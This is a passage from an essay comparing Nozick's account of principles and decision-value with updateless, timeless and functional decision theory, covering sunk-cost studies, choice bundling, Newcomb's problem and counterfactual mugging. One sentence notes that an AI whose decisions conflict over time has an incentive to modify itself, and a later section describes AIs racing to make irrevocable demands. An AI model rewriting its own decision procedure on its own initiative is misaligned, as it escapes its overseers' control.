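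Even if the effect is real, nobody in the experiment chose to pay more to make herself go, and Arkes and Blumer did not report whether the people who went more often were glad they did. Paying more would also have been an expensive way to increase attendance. Over the whole season, full-price buyers used about 0.9 more tickets than those who paid $8, so someone who turned down the $7 discount to get that effect would have paid about $7.60 for each extra ticket used. Full-price buyers paid an average of about $2.35 for each ticket they used.

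Their questionnaires show that the tendency can lead to worse choices when there is no temptation to resist. They asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more, and that they could not return either ticket. Of the 61 students, 33 chose the more expensive trip. In another case, a company could spend the last 10% of its budget on finishing a plane that was already inferior to a competitor's. Of 48 students, 41 would have finished it, but only 10 of 60 would have started such a project with the same remaining money. Other students rated the plane's chance of financial success, and those told of the earlier investment gave an average of 41 out of 100, compared with 34 for those who were not. This last result should worry anyone who plans to use sunk costs as Nozick suggests, because the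 investment that keeps her working on a project may also make her overestimate its chance of success.

These students, however, were answering hypothetical questions and had nothing to lose. In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the essayist Gwern argues that the convincing examples of harm come mostly from organizations, where pressures such as competition probably explain them better than psychology does. He also argues that the tendency may help individuals by encouraging them to learn. If that is right, Nozick's advice about the pill looks sound for most people, even if few use the tendency as deliberately as his theatergoer does.

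### Choosing a whole series at once

Experiments on bundling come closer to testing Nozick's main idea, that a person resists temptation better when one choice stands for many. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review of methods for making people more patient, covers four of these experiments. In three of the four, bundling made people discount delayed rewards less.

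Kirby and Guastello studied students, and Hofmeyr and colleagues studied smokers, using similar designs. Participants chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and faced the same choice again at regular intervals, such as every two weeks. One group chose freely each time. A second group did too, but the experimenters suggested at the start that their first choice would usually predict their later ones. A third group had to make a single choice for the whole series. In both studies, the second group was more patient than the first, and the third was more patient still. Ainslie, one of Hofmeyr's coauthors, has since described the effects as not dramatic, which he attributes to short series and small rewards.

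The forced choice supports the arithmetic of bundling but does not test a principle, because someone who has made it has no chance to lapse. Newer work mostly shares this limit. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, had 252 participants make choices that each produced one, three or nine rewards, to test whether adding up the discounted values predicts what people choose. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that, among cigarette smokers, the effect was larger for losses. This is encouraging for Nozick, because smokers and snackers mostly have to weigh present pleasure against a delayed loss of health. But in this study, too, a single choice brought about the whole series of outcomes.

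The suggestion is the nearest thing to a principle in these experiments, since the people who heard it could still take the smaller reward once and change their minds later. It had some effect, which supports the view that people choose differently when they see a choice as a sign of later ones. But the experimenters supplied the idea, and some participants may have taken it as a hint about what they ought to choose. The suggestion also concerned prediction, so the results cannot show whether symbolic utility adds anything.

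Outside the laboratory, the psychologist Reuven Dar and colleagues studied Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath and found that they had no urge to smoke then, although they had strong urges at other times. Dar's group found the same thing in flight attendants, who never smoke during flights because airlines ban it. So the urge may disappear simply because people are certain they will not smoke, rather than because they hold a personal principle. Someone who has only just adopted a principle doesn't yet have that certainty.

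## How does the account compare with precommitment, updatelessness and policy selection in AI decision theory?

An AI might be able to rewrite the way it makes decisions whenever that would be useful, which a person can't do. Researchers have asked what decision procedure such an agent would choose for itself. Their answers include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. Under each of these, as under Nozick's principles, the agent considers more than the single act it is about to take.

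All of these theories came much later than Nozick's book. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the first statement of updateless decision theory to August 2009, sixteen years after the book. There is little evidence that his account of principles influenced it or the others, and readers mostly have to make the comparison themselves. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) cites both the book and Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem, but he discusses the book for its proposal to combine two kinds of expected utility. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) credit Nozick with Newcomb's problem, but they list David Gauthier, not Nozick, among earlier writers with similar ideas.

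### Newcomb's problem and decision-value

In Newcomb's problem, a being who is very good at predicting people's choices offers someone two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. If she takes only the closed box, she will almost certainly find the million. But the being has already made its prediction, so the million is either there or it isn't, and in both cases she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

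Causal decision theorists count only what an act brings about, so they take both boxes. Evidential decision theorists consider how well things are likely to go given that one performs the act, so they take only the closed box. In 1969 Nozick favored taking both. By 1991 he doubted that anyone fully trusted either argument, because people waver when the amount in the open box changes. Few people who take both boxes would still do so if the open box held only one dollar, and few who take only the closed box would leave the open one behind if it held $900,000.

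Nozick therefore proposed that people should choose the act with the highest decision-value:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

CEU is the causal expected utility of act A, EEU its evidential expected utility and SU its symbolic utility, and each W is the weight the person gives to that term. Nozick thought each kind of reason had some legitimate force, and he didn't mean the weights to measure the person's uncertainty about which theory is correct. He did not say how large the weights should be, and he allowed that they might vary with the kind of decision.

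Suppose the being is right 99% of the time, utility is proportional to money, and the open box holds X dollars. Evidential expected utility is $990,000 for taking one box and $10,000 + X for taking both, so evidential reasoning favors one box until X reaches $980,000. Causal reasoning favors both boxes by X. Someone who gives the two equal weight and ignores symbolism will switch from one box to both when X reaches $490,000. If she gives evidential reasoning only a tenth of the weight, she will switch at $98,000. With the original $1,000 in the open box, she will take only the other box if evidential reasoning gets more than about a tenth of one percent of the weight.

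Yudkowsky invented a case to test this mixture. Half the subjects in a trial drink a soda that gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other half drink one that does the same for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda. On the evidential calculation, choosing chocolate is worth $799,000 more than choosing vanilla, but the choice cannot change which soda someone drank. A person who gives evidential and causal reasoning equal weight should therefore eat chocolate.

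Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends. Three of them took one box in Newcomb's problem, and all three then settled on vanilla in the other. Four people are very little evidence, and Nozick could reply that the weights differ between the problems. But he would have to explain why they differ, while Yudkowsky can explain the friends' choices without weights.

The cases differ because the predictor has a model of how the person reasons and the soda does not. Her choice and the prediction depend on the same computation, much as two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to a sum. A timeless reasoner chooses as though she were settling the result of that computation everywhere it occurs, so she takes one box and eats vanilla. Functional decision theory develops the same idea. Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason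 identically. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Each cooperates because the other will reach whatever conclusion she does.

Nozick had already seen a gap in arguments of this kind. If two people know that they will act alike, they know that they won't choose differently. It doesn't follow that they may exclude those outcomes before they start reasoning. They might reason in the same way from all four outcomes and both defect, in which case they still act alike.

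A functional decision theorist has to say what would have happened if that shared reasoning had produced a different result, although a fixed function has only one output for a given input. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes these logical counterfactuals as the theory's most problematic element. It proposes instead an agent that treats its own action as evidence about its universe, including which policy it is running. This avoids the counterfactuals by returning to a form of evidential decision theory, which Yudkowsky had hoped to replace.

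### Choosing a decision theory

Nozick also imagined pills that would turn a person into a consistent follower of one decision theory or another. A causal reasoner who expects many Newcomb problems with large payoffs should take the evidential pill, because it will cause future predictors to fill the closed box. In other cases the causal pill is better. Suppose the same genes incline people toward a certain career and toward a disease. An evidential reasoner avoids the career because choosing it would be evidence that she has the genes, although avoiding it does nothing for her health. If she expects many such choices, she should take the causal pill by her own evidential standards. Nozick concluded that there may be no decision principle that is best whatever the world is like.

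*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes this comparison more exact by treating an agent's decision theory as a variable that someone could set from outside. The result depends on how much setting it changes the prediction, which can range from determining it fully to having no effect. With the usual amounts of money, switching to one-boxing pays if it raises the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Taking the pill is therefore worthwhile before the being makes its prediction, but loses $1,000 if done afterwards.

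Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it would wish to have a different one. This is close to the pill argument, but Nozick wanted weights that people could adjust to the world they found themselves in, while Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that an agent would have no reason to replace, at least in problems he considered fair. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work appeared, adds a safety reason: an AI whose decisions conflict over time has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

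At the end of his lectures, Nozick applied decision-value to principles. Accepting a principle is an act, and a person should accept it if doing so has a higher decision-value than the alternatives. This is the closest he came to policy selection, but he still treated accepting a principle and following it as separate acts. For example, accepting a principle against snacking may have the highest decision-value in January, even if eating a biscuit has the highest in March.

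### Counterfactual mugging

Policy selection does away with the separate decision in March. The agent compares whole rules, each of which assigns an act to every observation it might make, and then does what the best rule assigns to the observation it actually gets. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the value of a rule f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

The sum runs over the possible histories of the world. U(E) is the utility of history E, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives that history if it follows f. The agent can do the whole calculation before any observation arrives and then just look up the answer when one does.

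*Counterfactual Mugging*, posted by Vladimir Nesov in March 2009, shows how strange the answer can be. In LessWrong's current version, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid on tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
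| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, anyone who cares about money would want to be a person who pays. But Nesov supposes that she first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. She had no chance to precommit, she will never meet Omega again, and paying only costs her $100.

An updateless agent pays, for reasons Wei Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai has the reader imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives all the AI's memories and sensory data as one input. The algorithm works out what would follow from a given output in every world it cares about. It still counts the world where the coin landed the other way, because Omega's prediction there depends on the same output. In this first version the algorithm chose an output for one input at a time. Dai later revised it to choose a whole rule that assigns outputs to inputs. The difference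 matters if, for example, two copies of an agent receive different numbers and win only by making different choices. Neither copy can work out its part without a rule that covers both numbers.

An agent can also select policies without being updateless. At every step, the learning agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) score a set of candidate policies, act on the best one, and update their beliefs before scoring the policies again. They do this in Newcomb-like environments too. Whether an agent like this would pay Omega depends on whether its update preserves anything about the branch that didn't happen.

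### Where Nozick's account differs

LessWrong's page introduces updateless decision theory with hyperbolic discounting, the pattern Nozick took from Ainslie, and treats both this and Omega's coin-toss problem as examples of conflicting desires over time. But Nozick's tempted person changes her preference without learning anything new. The person facing Omega wants more money throughout, and her conflict arises because she learns how the coin landed. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction about precommitment. Odysseus has himself tied up because he expects his preferences to change, whereas a causal reasoner who binds herself in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem does so to influence the predictor.

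This matters for deciding which standpoint should take priority. Someone who first hears of Omega's game after the coin lands tails will prefer to keep her $100 from then on, so Nozick's majority test supports refusing to pay. An updateless agent decides from the standpoint before the toss, even if she never occupied it.

Policy selection also doesn't solve the problem of temptation by itself. In the earlier example with five pairs of rewards, the person's favorite plan on the day before the first small reward was to give in once and hold out afterwards, and a policy can include that exception. If she judges policies by her preferences on day 0, the best one is to hold out every time. But then she needs a reason to defer to those preferences, and Sen had asked Nozick for such a reason.

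The two kinds of agent also have different reasons for following through. Nozick's agent still chooses the act with the highest value at the time, and her principle works by adding a disutility to the tempting act. An updateless agent needs no such penalty, because she never evaluates acts apart from the policies they belong to. She resembles McClennen's resolute chooser in this respect, except that she doesn't need to have made a plan. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say their agents don't need binding precommitments and can adopt the best disposition on the spot.

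After tails in Omega's game, paying neither causes nor indicates a gain, so its causal and evidential expected utilities are both −$100. If the three terms of decision-value have equal weight, paying needs a symbolic utility worth more than $200 to beat refusing. Nozick might have allowed this, since he thought people could gain utility by achieving symbolically what they could not achieve in fact. Paying might stand for being the sort of person who would have won on heads. But an agent who pays for this reason does so because of what the act means to her now, whereas an updateless agent would pay even if it meant nothing to her.

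Nozick and Yudkowsky also disagree about where the link between acts comes from. Nozick thinks a person creates it by adopting a principle, whereas for Yudkowsky the link between a timeless reasoner's choice and the predictor's model exists whether or not she has adopted anything.

The shared computation does not by itself fill the gap in Nozick's account. The same person will decide about a biscuit today and another tomorrow in much the same way, so perhaps both choices depend on one procedure. But that procedure can give different answers to different inputs, just as two calculators give the same answer only when given the same sum. Tomorrow she may be less hungry, and she will remember what she did today. The procedure might also be the rule "just this once", which permits today's biscuit but not tomorrow's.

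*Anthropic Decision Theory* describes an intermediate case called self-confirming linkings. These are beliefs about how an agent's decision relates to others' decisions, and they are true if the agents believe them. For example, two agents might act alike because each expects the other to do as she does. This is closer to what Nozick needed, because the belief helps create the connection. But it also has the weakness of his principles, since the connection disappears if people stop believing in it.

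### Is it rational to follow through?

Causal decision theorists can accept the pill argument and still take both boxes, because they distinguish between a disposition that is good to have and an act that is rational to perform. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Someone who takes both is certain to get $1,000 more than if she took one. Schwarz considers taking both the rational choice, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality. Nozick wondered whether people who accept being poorer for this reason attach symbolic utility to being rational as they understand it.

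Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice it expects, however a person reasons, and that anyone can take one box. A being that paid people only for choosing in alphabetical order, by contrast, would be unfair to those who reasoned differently. They also point out that a causal reasoner would bind herself in advance to take one box. That shows one-boxing is useful from an earlier standpoint, which causal theorists already accept, but not why that standpoint should govern the choice once the boxes are full.

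Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, argues that a theory of rationality should reliably help people get what they value, given their beliefs. He proposes that agents follow the plan that was best at the beginning, because people who always choose the act that is best now do worse when others can predict them. If rationality means success in this sense, the case for following the original plan is strong. But someone who thinks rationality concerns what an act can still achieve has no reason to accept that definition.

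*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests setting aside the dispute about rationality and thinking of such choices as cooperation with one's past self. This makes paying Omega sound more natural, but it invites Thoma's objection that the later self never agreed to anything. The past self hadn't asked for anything either, because she had never heard of Omega's game.

Omega's game is also harder to defend as fair. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces No-mega, who gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose a person will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Omega's game. Her expected gain is $4,950 × (1 − p) if she is a payer and $10,000 × p if she is a refuser, so she does better as a refuser if p is above about 33%. An updateless agent can include this in her calculation, but her answer then depends on which predictors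 she expected to meet, much as Nozick's choice of pill depended on the world.

An updateless agent can still use what she has learned, because her policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. Critics' further objection that she ignores what she has learned is therefore not quite right. Dai gives the example of an AI that has to predict the color of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. Its best policy is to give the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, so after one red ball it lowers its estimate from 1/2 to 4/9, just as ordinary updating would. But an updateless agent still cares about possibilities that she has ruled out.

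That concern can look sensible in a symmetrical game, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands and pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 for certain. However, an evidential reasoner can pay here too, because paying now is evidence that she would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. The original game is the real test, because an agent who is asked to pay there can no longer get the $10,000. An updateless agent also has to trust the beliefs she started with. If they were badly wrong, she may go on paying for possibilities that never deserved much weight.

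Agents can also race to commit first. Suppose two AIs have to divide $100 and get nothing if their demands add up to more. If one irrevocably demands $90, the other does best to accept $10. Each therefore has reason to commit before it learns what the other has done, and if both demand $90, both get nothing. Being updateless could make this worse, because an agent that ignores threats by policy won't back down when it learns that the other committed first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theorists resist extortion, and a policy of refusing unfair demands would discourage opponents who can predict it. But two agents with that policy could disagree about what is fair, and then neither would give way.

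A person's earlier and later selves don't race to commit, because the earlier self always moves first. The earlier self can still be wrong, as when Schelling woke up cold because he had gone to bed with one blanket too few.
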